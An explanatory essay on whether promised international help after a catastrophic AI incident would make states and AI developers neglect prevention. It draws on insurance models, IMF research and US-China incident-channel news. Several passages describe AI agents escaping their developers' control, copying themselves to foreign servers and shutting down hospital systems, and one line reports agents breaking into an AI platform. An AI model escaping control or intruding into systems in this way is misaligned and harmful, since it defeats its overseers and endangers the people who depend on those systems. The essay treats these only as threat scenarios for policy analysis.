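# Is moral hazard a serious worry when states promise to help each other in a catastrophic AI incident?

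## What international help in an AI emergency would be, and what moral hazard means

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists developed the idea for insurance, and critics have since raised it as an objection to bank rescues, flood relief and loans to indebted governments. Governments and researchers are now considering how states might warn and help one another if an AI system caused a disaster, and the idea applies there too. Suppose a government pays for testing, inspection and computer security, and other states then promise to help if an AI system developed by a company on its territory goes badly wrong. The government might then spend less on those precautions.

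### The terms

A catastrophic AI incident is an event that an AI system causes or enables, and that kills or injures many people or does damage on the scale of a major disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) sets the lower limit at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. It matches this limit to the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters and to California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, whose threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.

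Zhang and colleagues consider two routes to such an event. In one, an AI system gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction. In the other, a system escapes its developers' control and gathers resources to copy itself. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, adds a simultaneous failure at the few AI providers that banks, hospitals and food distributors might all come to depend on.

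The thresholds are minimums, and the events above them differ enormously in size. A large economy can pay for a billion dollars of damage without foreign money, while an engineered pandemic might leave no country with doctors to spare. An argument about promised help can therefore be right for one of these events and wrong for the other.

The source state is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the incident begins. This state is obvious for a nuclear reactor but can be harder to identify for AI, because a company may train a model in one country and run it on rented computers in a second, while a customer in a third gives it the instruction that leads to the harm. The definition mentions jurisdiction to include the company's home government, which can regulate the developer wherever the computers are.

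Prevention is what a state spends or requires in advance to make an incident less likely. For example, Chinese regulators require providers of generative AI services that can sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes, and compare measures that limit harm once an incident has started to fire escapes. Promised help, which other states or an international body have said in advance they will give, would be something like a fire brigade from the next town.

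Bicycle insurance shows how moral hazard works. Suppose a €600 bicycle has a 20% chance of being stolen this year if the owner uses a cheap lock, and a heavy lock costing €50 cuts the chance to 5%. Without insurance, the heavy lock reduces the owner's expected loss by €90 (15% of €600), so it is worth buying. If an insurer will pay 80% of the bicycle's value after a theft, the owner stands to lose only €120, and the heavy lock reduces the expected loss by only €18 (15% of €120). A sensible owner won't buy it, so thefts go up and the insurer pays most of the losses.

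Moral hazard can arise without dishonesty, and insurance does not always cause it. If the insurer paid only 20%, the owner would still stand to lose €480, and the heavy lock would save €72, which is more than its price. The effect depends on how much of the loss someone else covers and how much precautions cost. Both are hard to estimate for a state and an AI system. A state could also suffer losses that no helper can replace, including its citizens' lives. Precautions may also be harder to check, since an insurer can ask for a photograph of the lock, but a foreign government may have no way to see what its neighbour spends on testing.

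### What the help would consist of

"Help" covers several different things, and they do not all carry the same risk of moral hazard. Chinese emergency law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides the work into four phases: preparation, monitoring and warning, rescue, and rebuilding. China's cybersecurity standards committee has adopted the same scheme for generative AI. The scheme is a convenient way to lay out who could do what for whom.

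Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, gets out of a company's test environment, copies itself to servers in several countries and shuts down hospital computers. The source state, where the agent escaped, can warn other governments early, telling them what the agent is and how it gets in, so that they can fix the vulnerability or disconnect the hospitals. This helps the other states but spares the source state almost none of its own losses, so a duty to warn gives it little reason to be careless. A foreign government may also notice the agent before its developer does and warn the source state.

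Containment help is technical assistance that stops or limits the incident itself. Foreign governments could order data centres to shut down copies of the AI on their soil, trace any that remain and patch the systems under attack. This protects the helpers as well as the source state, so they would probably do much of it without a prior promise.

The source state may also lack the means to fight the incident at home. Other states could then lend it experts, computing power or access to a strong AI model that finds the weaknesses the agent is using. Few states could offer such a model, because American and Chinese companies make the most powerful ones. Medical and infrastructure relief, meaning doctors, drugs, generators and engineers, is more familiar. A hospital without working computers needs this help whatever the cause. Finally, states could send money or supplies to compensate for losses.

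Compensation is the form of help most like an insurance payout, so moral hazard is probably strongest there. Containment help is a less clear case. If foreign technicians can stop an incident in an hour that would otherwise run for a week, the danger is smaller, and a government that trims its prevention budget a little may be responding sensibly. Moral hazard is only the part of the cut that happens because others bear some of the burden, whether by giving money, sending staff or suffering damage that crosses the border.

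### Why anyone proposes it

The most obvious reason to help is that it saves lives. The reason that bears on moral hazard is that the prospect of help may encourage governments to report incidents. A government that discovers an incident on its own territory has good reason to keep quiet. It can expect blame and claims for damages, it may expose what its companies or its military can do, and foreign customers may drop its products. It may also fear that a rival will mistake the incident for an attack. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considered a case in which AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted him as saying it is unclear how either capital would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

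A government's silence about an AI incident is harmful because software spreads quickly and the first hours matter most. An offer of help gives the government something to gain by reporting. European officials use a milder version of this reasoning with companies. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a firm that reports a serious incident does not admit wrongdoing by doing so. That makes reporting less risky, while help would add a reward.

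A government confident enough of foreign help to report a disaster early is also confident enough to take that help into account when it sets its inspection budget a year before the disaster. Some proposals attach conditions to the help, aiming to preserve the incentive to report early while limiting carelessness about prevention.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Writers on AI emergencies usually take two nuclear treaties as their model. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By September the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency.

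Under the first convention, if a state has an accident that may send significant radiation across a border, it must immediately notify the Agency and the states in danger and give them the data they need. Under the assistance convention, a state in trouble may ask any other party for help, directly or through the Agency. Parties tell the Agency beforehand, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and it may ask for reimbursement.

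A state asked for help may also refuse. Even the treaty that people cite as the precedent for promised help therefore requires states only to answer a request, not to send help. A finance minister could not safely rely on it when cutting a reactor inspectorate. Neither convention covers compensation for victims, which states have addressed in separate liability treaties.

The nearest AI equivalent of the notification convention is an arrangement between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and said that Washington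 had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counted the first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, whose next exchange was due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in the announcement.

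The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, the second round of the dialogue was to follow on 27 November. At the start of December it was still unclear whether the officials had met that day and what, if anything, they had settled about the channel.

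Much about the channel is still undecided. One investor quoted before the Shenzhen summit asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained what happens after an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

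Part of that first step is in place. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of 24 hours in California for incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours under a New York law for safety incidents, and two days under the EU code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the American deadlines are in state laws, and federal officials would have to call Beijing.

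A working line would still be useful. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the proposed system does not require the two sides to trust each other strategically, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. But the channel is hardly a source of moral hazard, because neither government has promised in its public statements to do anything for the other after a call.

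On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a more ambitious request, for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, the body would set containment standards for the industry and keep an eventually public registry of significant security incidents. The signatories also wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. "Containment" in the letter means keeping a system inside its test environment, which is prevention, whereas containment help begins after a system has got out.

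Wilkinson and colleagues come closest to discussing emergency response, although they focus mainly on what follows a crisis. They think binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible for now, but that a disaster could suddenly make them possible, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance for quick adoption, give national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and build back-channels like the Cold War "red phones". They also call for investment in shutdown protocols, circuit breakers and ways to distribute patches. Containment help would need these tools, but Wilkinson and colleagues propose them for crisis response in general and do not suggest that states promise to use them on each other's behalf.

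Such a promise would be hard to obtain, perhaps because of the access it might require. They write that China cannot accept verification rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to training processes. A foreign team trying to trace and stop a runaway Chinese model might need that access, and American companies would be no more willing to grant it.

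So the existing arrangements and proposals deal with warning, standards and coordination far more than with help. No treaty on emergency assistance for AI appears to exist, so most of the evidence on whether one would make governments careless has to come by analogy from floods, bank rescues and nuclear accidents.

People can take three different positions on this question. The first is that a catastrophic incident would harm the source state so badly that no plausible offer of help could tempt it to neglect prevention. The second is that promised help would still weaken prevention, because governments weigh whether each extra inspection or test is worth the money, and even a promise of partial help makes the last one look less worthwhile. The third is that carelessness matters less than two other problems: governments would misstate or exploit AI dangers to obtain help or concessions, and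 those able to help would favour their allies over the countries in greatest need.

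## The case that a state's own losses keep it careful

On this view, foreign help would relieve the source state of only a small share of a disaster's losses. If help covers 3% of the loss, the government keeps 97% of its original reason to be careful. Proponents can accept that promised help slightly weakens prevention, but they think this matters little compared with the good the help does.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises, have made this argument about their own institution. Critics had said that a country expecting a rescue loan would borrow recklessly. Lane and Phillips (2002), in *Moral Hazard*, conceded that a fund which reduces the cost of a crisis will make borrowers and lenders somewhat more willing to risk one, but said the real question was how much. In 1997 most of the IMF's standard loan programmes gave a country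 access to between 0.5% and 1% of its national output a year, which is small compared with a typical foreign debt. IMF staff have an interest in this conclusion, and some research disagrees with it. *International financial rescues and debtor-country moral hazard*, from the Bank of England, reports some support for moral hazard among debtor governments. The argument about size can easily be checked in a simple model.

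### The government's choice

Let e be what a government spends on prevention in a year, and p(e) the chance of a catastrophic AI incident that year at that level of spending. S is the counted loss, meaning the part of the total loss that the government takes into account when it decides. H is the part of S that foreign help would remove. The government wants to make this sum as small as possible:

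e + p(e) × (S − H)

The first term is what the government spends on prevention, and the second is the loss it should expect in an average year, after help. Economists use the same set-up for computer security. In *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), for example, an organisation chooses its security budget to minimise the sum of that budget and the expected loss from a breach.

The chance should fall as spending rises, and each extra dollar should achieve less than the one before, because a sensible government buys the most effective tests first. A convenient formula with both properties is

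p(e) = p₀ × exp(−e/k)

where p₀ is the chance if the government spends nothing, exp is the exponential function, and k measures how expensive safety is. If k is $1 billion, every extra $0.69 billion of spending halves the chance.

At any level of spending, one more dollar lowers the chance by p(e)/k, and so lowers the expected loss by p(e) × (S − H)/k dollars. The government should go on spending as long as the extra dollar saves more than a dollar. It stops when the saving is exactly one dollar, which happens when

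p(e) = k/(S − H)

Putting this back into the formula for p(e) gives the budget, with ln for the natural logarithm:

e = k × ln(p₀ × (S − H)/k)

Without help, H is zero and the yearly chance of an incident settles at k/S, so help multiplies that chance by S/(S − H). This factor depends only on the share of the counted loss that help removes, not on p₀ or k. That is useful because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much safety a billion dollars buys.

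In an invented example, k is $1 billion, p₀ is 10%, the counted loss is $500 billion and help would remove $15 billion of it. The promise of help cuts the government's yearly spending by 0.8%, from about $3.91 billion to about $3.88 billion, and raises the yearly chance of an incident from 0.200% to 0.206%. The budget falls by less than the 3% that help takes off the loss because spending follows the logarithm of the loss. A government facing twice the loss would spend only another $0.69 billion.

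A treaty might change less than this, since a source state may expect some help without one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of whether insurers could make AI developers safer, notes that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to their own citizens and industries after a major disaster. If the same is even partly true between states, the promise adds only the help a state can now count on beyond what it already expected. Suppose the state in the example already expected $10 billion. A promise that raised the figure to $15 billion would then raise the chance of an incident by about 1%, instead of the 3% calculated earlier.

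### When help does more good than harm

A slightly higher chance of disaster may be a fair price for a much smaller disaster. To compare the two, let L be the worldwide loss from an incident, including the source state's share, and R the part of L that help averts. Without help, the expected worldwide loss in a year is (k/S) × L. With help it is (k/(S − H)) × (L − R). The second figure is larger only when

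H/S > R/L

Promised help raises the expected worldwide loss only if it removes a larger share of the source state's counted loss (H/S) than of the world's loss (R/L). Suppose, again with invented figures, that L is $1,000 billion and that help averts $200 billion of it. R/L is then 20%, far more than the 3% for H/S, so the expected worldwide loss falls from $2.0 billion a year to about $1.65 billion.

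The test distinguishes between kinds of help that reduce the source state's caution equally. In each row below, help relieves the source state of $15 billion out of $500 billion, so the yearly chance rises to 0.206%.

| Promised help (invented figures) | Removed from the source state's loss (H) | Averted worldwide (R) | Expected worldwide loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $2.00 billion |
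| Compensation | $15 billion | 0 | $2.06 billion |
| Relief that works only inside the source state | $15 billion | $15 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Containment help that mostly protects other states | $15 billion | $200 billion | $1.65 billion |

Compensation always fails the test. It moves a loss from the source state to the donors without making it smaller, so R is zero and even a modest payment raises the expected worldwide loss. The increase in the example is small, about $60 million a year, and people who care about fairness to victims might well accept it. Containment help does better on the test because stopping an incident also protects people outside the source state. Shutting down the foreign copies of an escaped AI agent, for example, may save the source state little but save other countries a great deal.

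The comparison leaves out what the helpers pay. They pay for an operation only when an incident happens, so a $10 billion operation with a 0.206% chance of being needed each year would cost them about $21 million a year on average, compared with a gain of $350 million. Keeping specialist teams ready would cost money every year and could matter more.

Containment help does not automatically pass the test. If it cuts losses by the same proportion at home and abroad, the chance of an incident rises enough to leave the expected loss unchanged, and the only gain is that the source state spends less on prevention. Very effective help aimed at the source state can even do harm. For example, a service might save the source state $400 billion of its $500 billion loss, and other countries $100 billion of theirs. H/S is then 80% and R/L is 50%. The yearly chance of an incident rises fivefold, to 1%,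 and the expected worldwide loss rises from $2 billion to $5 billion a year. The case for containment help therefore depends on where it prevents damage as well as how much it prevents.

Legal writers have drawn a similar distinction without a formal model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), an article on liability for AI damage that crosses borders, accepts that fast-moving crises often need heavy state involvement, including international cooperation. It treats compensation schemes underwritten by states or international bodies as the contested issue, since they could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and could even start a race to the bottom in AI regulation. That argument is mainly about careless developers, but a government that regulates them faces the same temptation if it can leave part of the bill to other governments.

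### Losses that no helper can repay

Besides money, S includes deaths and other losses that no donor can make good. Ministers who let a disaster happen may lose office, and foreign generators and doctors will not win back their voters. A country that leads in AI could lose customers and engineers to its rivals. Public trust in the technology may collapse, and the government would then lose the benefits it had hoped to gain from AI.

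In the model, these losses increase S but not H, so S/(S − H) moves closer to one. Suppose an incident does $100 billion of damage that money can repair, and other states promise to pay half. A government that cared only about the repair bill would let the yearly chance double. If it also counts the deaths, the political damage and the harm to its AI industry as a $400 billion loss, S is $500 billion and H is $50 billion, and the chance rises by 11%. Putting a dollar figure on deaths and lost office is crude, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the figure.

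The loss of trust also affects how much help arrives. Trout considers an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station that turned much of the public against the industry. In the worst case, the AI industry could shrink or collapse, and consumers could go without its benefits for a generation while society found another way to manage the risks. A government might respond by rescuing the developers or punishing them. Trout points out that these responses are to some extent mutually exclusive, so anyone who expects a regulatory backlash should worry less about charity hazard, the carelessness that comes from expecting a government rescue.

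Trout writes about companies and their own government, but the reasoning extends to states. After a disaster that killed people in several countries, voters there would probably want restrictions on the source state's AI products, and their governments would find it hard to send that state money. A source state is most tempted to count on sympathy for disasters too large to handle alone, but those are also the most likely to make others angry with it.

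Backlash works better against rescue money than against emergency assistance. Trout also counts containment services and relief to victims as a kind of charity, because they spare the responsible company costs it would otherwise bear. The 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico suggests how backlash and help can occur together. After what he calls a cursory look, Trout thinks government charity there was quite limited, yet the companies unquestionably relied on the government's emergency services and funds. This is fairly good news for promised help between states, since anger would tend to cut off compensation, which fails the test above, and leave containment, which can pass it.

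There are also reasons to doubt that fear of losing their reputation keeps anyone careful. An accident would hurt the whole AI industry, and the developer that caused it would bear only part of the damage, so Trout expects companies to cut corners. A source state would be in the same position if an accident in the United States or China turned the public against both countries' systems. It would lose trade, but it might keep its lead. Trout adds that American nuclear operators set up an effective self-regulatory body only after Three Mile Island.

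### Slow, uncertain and repayable help

A finance ministry should count a promise of $15 billion at full value only if it is sure of receiving the money. If it thinks there is an even chance that help will come, it should count $7.5 billion, and the yearly chance of an incident then rises by 1.5% instead of 3.1%. Delay also lowers the value of containment help, which loses most of its value once an agent has spread.

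The IMF's record gives states reason to doubt that promised help will arrive. Lane and Phillips note that the IMF pays out its loans in stages, and that later payments depend on the borrower's programme staying on track. In some rescues, money that individual governments had announced never arrived. Before Russia's 1998 crisis, some investors talked of a "moral hazard play", buying Russian debt in the belief that the country was too big for others to let it fail. The IMF approved more lending to Russia that summer, but in August Russia devalued its currency and defaulted on part of its domestic debt, and no quick rescue followed. A state that relied on an AI assistance treaty would be taking a comparable risk, particularly if the treaty, like the nuclear assistance convention, let others refuse.

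Such a treaty might also let helpers reclaim their costs, and under some conditions repayment can remove moral hazard altogether. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer (2004), in *The Mussa Theorem*, formalised an argument by the economist Mike Mussa. If the IMF charges an interest rate that covers its risk, and the borrowing government acts in its taxpayers' interest, any resulting change in the government's behaviour is efficient, even if it becomes less cautious. The borrower has paid for a cheaper way to deal with a crisis, so nobody else bears its losses.

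Suppose a foreign team costs $1 billion to send to an AI incident, saves the source state $15 billion, and then bills it. The source state will still trim its prevention budget, much as a town that has paid for a fire engine may spend less on sprinklers. If the help were compensation instead, full repayment would cancel both the benefit and the effect on prevention. But the theorem concerns a borrower and its creditors. An AI incident can also injure people in countries outside the bargain, and repaying the helpers does nothing for them if the trimmed budget makes the incident more likely. The test of H/S against R/L still applies to their losses, with H reduced by the size of the bill.

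Kim (2007), in *Unconditional IMF Financial Support and Investor Moral Hazard*, tried to measure the two effects. Kim simulated a country's borrowing without the IMF, with IMF loans at a fair price, and with IMF loans at a subsidised price. The difference between the last two cases isolated moral hazard, which affected interest rates far less than the reduced danger of a crisis did. This supports the first position only indirectly, because Kim studied the carelessness of investors and held the borrowing country's behaviour fixed, whereas the worry with AI is about the government's behaviour.

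### What the result depends on

The model's government is simpler than any real one. It knows how much safety its money buys, and it judges losses by their average, so a 0.2% chance of losing $500 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. It also spends only on making an incident less likely, though some real precautions, such as circuit breakers, would make one less severe. Some of these simplifications could change the answer, though others are harmless.

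The exact shape of p(e) matters little. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard model of security spending, which Gordon and Loeb introduced in 2002 with two possible shapes. One is the exponential curve used above, in different notation. The other sets the chance of a breach at v/(az + 1)^b, where z is spending, v is the chance with no new spending, and a and b are constants. If the government follows the same steps with this second curve, help multiplies the chance by S/(S − H) raised to the power b/(b + 1). That power is less than one, so the effect is always smaller than with the exponential curve. With b equal to one, the 3.1% rise in the example becomes 1.5%. The exponential curve is therefore the less favourable of the two for the view that help does little harm.

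The smoothness of the two curves matters more, because it lets the government adjust its budget a dollar at a time, and many real decisions are all or nothing. Suppose a testing institute would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 0.4% to 0.2%, at a cost of $0.98 billion a year. With $500 billion at stake, the institute saves the government an expected $1 billion a year, so the government builds it. If other states promise $15 billion of help, the institute saves only $0.97 billion, and the government does not build it. The chance of an incident is then twice what it would have been, because of help that covers 3% of the loss. This can happen only if the institute costs between $0.97 billion and $1 billion a year, so a small promise of help would rarely tip the decision. But the model's 3% is an average over many possible decisions, and the effect on any one of them may be much larger.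 *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* finds more generally that the effort insured people make need not change smoothly with the terms of their policies, or even always in the same direction.

Both Gordon–Loeb curves imply that the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss that the organisation would expect without new spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains as the defender does. The defender's best budget can then jump, rather than change smoothly, as conditions change, and in some cases it is rational to spend as much as the whole potential loss. Gordon and Loeb's figures are generally too low for such a defender. This implies that the example understates what a careful government should spend, though the finding applies more to AI catastrophes that begin with deliberate misuse,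 such as an attempt to build a biological weapon, than to accidents. It does not show whether promised help would make the budget jump downwards.

A smaller complication is that the government in the example fixes its budget for the year and faces at most one incident. In the model of Callegaro and colleagues, each attack makes another more likely for a while, as happens when many attackers learn of the same weakness, and the defender can raise its spending as attacks arrive. If AI incidents came in bursts like this, the helpers' experts might still be busy with the first when the second began. A prudent government would then count on less help, making H smaller.

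This argument depends most on H being small compared with S. Help that covered half of the counted loss would double the chance of an incident, and help that covered nine-tenths would multiply it by ten, up to the limit of p₀, where the government spends nothing. Help would cover far less than that for a source state with a large economy and a $500 billion disaster. It could cover a large share for a small country with a $2 billion incident, because a few rich donors may be able to pay most of the bill. The share may also be large if a government's ministers count only part of what the country would lose. Kim mentions one of his earlier models, in which the government also cares about the political cost of reform. When it is offered loans without conditions, it reforms less, and the country may be worse off.

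## The case that promised help would still weaken prevention

Critics who expect promised help to weaken prevention can accept the model and dispute only how much of the loss a government counts. In the worked example, the government set its budget by counting the full $500 billion the country stood to lose. Real ministers may count much less, in which case the same $15 billion of help would cover a far larger share of the loss they consider.

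### Governments that count only part of the loss

Suppose ministers count only $50 billion of the damage, because much of it would come after the next election or take forms that nobody would blame on them. The other figures are the same as in the earlier containment example, where help saved the source state $15 billion and averted $200 billion of a $1,000 billion worldwide loss.

| Counted loss (S) | Promised help (H) | Yearly spending on prevention | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected worldwide loss per year |
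|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | None | $3.91 billion | 0.20% | $2.0 billion |
| $500 billion | $15 billion | $3.88 billion | 0.21% | $1.65 billion |
| $50 billion | None | $1.61 billion | 2.0% | $20 billion |
| $50 billion | $15 billion | $1.25 billion | 2.9% | $22.9 billion |

When others promise to help, the short-sighted government cuts its budget by 22%, and the yearly chance of an incident rises by 43%. The help was beneficial in the first example but is harmful here, because it removes 30% of the loss that ministers count but only 20% of the world's loss. With these figures, the promise makes the world worse off whenever the loss that ministers count is below $75 billion.

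Still, the ministers' short-sightedness causes most of the increase in expected loss in the table. It raises the worldwide figure from $2 billion a year to $20 billion, and the help then adds $2.9 billion. Persuading the same ministers to count $100 billion would bring the figure down to about $9.4 billion, even with the promise in place.

The example also assumes, oddly, that ministers overlook nine-tenths of the damage at home yet count every dollar of the help. If they overlooked nine-tenths of the help as well, H would be $1.5 billion and the chance of an incident would rise by only 3%, as it did before. So critics need to explain why ministers would notice help more readily than harm.

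American voters may supply one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They compared the vote for the president's party in each county with the damage from natural disasters there, and with federal spending there on relief and on preparedness in the previous three years. Their method allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections.

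Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on the vote, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. The damage itself had no clear effect either, although the estimates leaned towards a small penalty for the party in power.

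Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next dollar would probably prevent less, since governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Even so, with returns this high, it is unlikely that the government kept spending until the last dollar prevented only a dollar of damage. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness.

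If ministers elsewhere face similar voters, a disaster loses them few votes, and the relief that follows may even win them some. Foreign money would let them hand out more relief without raising taxes. This would support the critics' claim that promised help weakens prevention, at least when the help is compensation.

It fits containment help much less well. Voters rewarded relief that went straight to individuals, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, but not collective relief, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris. Shutting down copies of a runaway AI agent is highly collective help. Ministers who think only of votes would then ignore the containment help as well as most of the damage, and the promise would change their budget very little.

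A catastrophic AI incident might also affect an election more than most floods do. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled first response, which the news media had covered intensively. But such attention fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. Governments set most of their prevention budgets in years when few people are thinking about the last disaster.

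These results come from American presidential elections, so they say little about the Chinese government, which does not depend on competitive elections.

### Companies that expect a rescue

Governments make the rules, but AI developers do most of the prevention. They test their models, guard them against theft and decide when to release them. A promise of help between states could therefore weaken prevention if the companies expected to benefit from it, even if no government cut its own spending on prevention.

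Trout sets two conditions for this charity hazard to appear in the AI industry. The possible disasters must be large enough to force the government to respond, and the government must regard the industry as too important to the economy or national security to let it fail. He considers the first met as long as nobody can rule out AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction or AI agents that disable critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is becoming more plausible, since American administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical.

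Cheap loans or government contracts after a disaster would reduce a developer's losses, as a bailout would. Containment at public expense would too, and promised help between states would enlarge that subsidy. If a developer let an agent escape, foreign experts and data centres would help limit the damage, and the developer might never be charged for it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. The company did not fund his article, but insurers would gain business if developers stopped expecting free help.

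How much the subsidy matters depends on the size of the incident, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and is legally liable for all the harm it does. If its agent would cause $60 billion of damage and foreign help cuts this to $40 billion, the company's loss falls by a third, and so does its reason to be careful. If the agent would cause $500 billion of damage and help cuts this to $300 billion, the company loses everything either way, so containment help doesn't change its already weak incentives. Only a rescue that kept the company in business would weaken them further.

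The effect also depends on the company's finances. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout discusses, a firm that mainly fears bankruptcy after an accident may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears running out of revenue takes too little. Foreign help could make the first firm less careful, because it makes a ruinous claim less likely. A start-up racing to earn its first profits has little of this caution to lose.

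Governments can try to charge companies for protection, but they often do it badly. The American programme that backs terrorism insurance charges nearly flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than comparable programmes in other rich countries did. The government eventually withdrew its guarantee for nuclear power because of charity hazard and made operators insure one another. But Trout also credits both programmes with leading companies to buy more private insurance, because a clear and limited public guarantee made the remaining risk manageable. A promise that states the limits of help might do less harm than a vague expectation of unlimited rescue.

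Regulators could face the same temptation as companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, by Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, warns, as mentioned earlier, that publicly backed compensation might start a race to the bottom in AI regulation. Tran asks what would justify using public money to cover the risks of a private technology. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines partly because vaccination benefits everyone, and it is less clear that AI products do.

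A common fund can reward a state for weakening its own safety rules. Suppose ten states each pay a tenth of all compensation for AI disasters. If one state dropped a testing rule, expected claims from its territory would rise by $100 million a year, but it would attract developers that pay $30 million a year in tax. The state would pay only $10 million of the extra claims, so it would gain $20 million a year. If all ten states drop the rule, no developer has a reason to move, the industry becomes more dangerous, and each state pays an extra $100 million a year.

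The race would stop if each state's contribution matched the risk on its territory, but the fund's managers would need to know how well each state supervises its developers. No such fund exists, so Tran's warning rests on reasoning and on analogies with other industries. The race also depends on developers being willing to move. The companies with the most powerful models are American and Chinese, and neither government seems likely to lose them over one testing rule. Smaller states that compete for data centres would feel more pressure.

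### Threats to refuse help

Helpers might try to prevent carelessness by warning that they will not rescue a state that neglected its precautions, but the state may not believe them. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly refuse relief after a major disaster to its own citizens and industries, to whom it has obligations. States owe each other much less, but they have a selfish reason to help when an incident crosses borders.

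In the example, containment help averts $200 billion of damage, only $15 billion of which would fall on the source state. Suppose the operation costs the helpers $10 billion. If they carried out a threat to stay away, they would suffer $185 billion of damage to save $10 billion. The source state can work this out too, so it has little reason to believe the threat. Economists call this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper who cannot bear to refuse has no way to make others careful.

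The previous section treated the same fact as reassuring, since a state that expects help anyway learns little from a promise. Both conclusions can be true. Some carelessness would exist without a treaty, but a treaty would add to it by making help more effective, because teams that have trained together and already agreed on access to each other's systems will do more than teams that improvise. If improvised help would save the source state $5 billion and planned help $15 billion, the short-sighted government in the table would already face a yearly chance of 2.2% without a treaty. The treaty would raise it further, to 2.9%.

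Helpers can also sometimes protect themselves without helping the source state. If an AI agent escapes, they can patch their own systems, shut down copies of the agent within their borders and block traffic from the source state. The source state's hospitals would stay offline while everyone else's recovered. A threat to withhold help could therefore be believable if the helpers acted early enough. It would be much less believable for an engineered virus, which is easiest to stop where it first appears.

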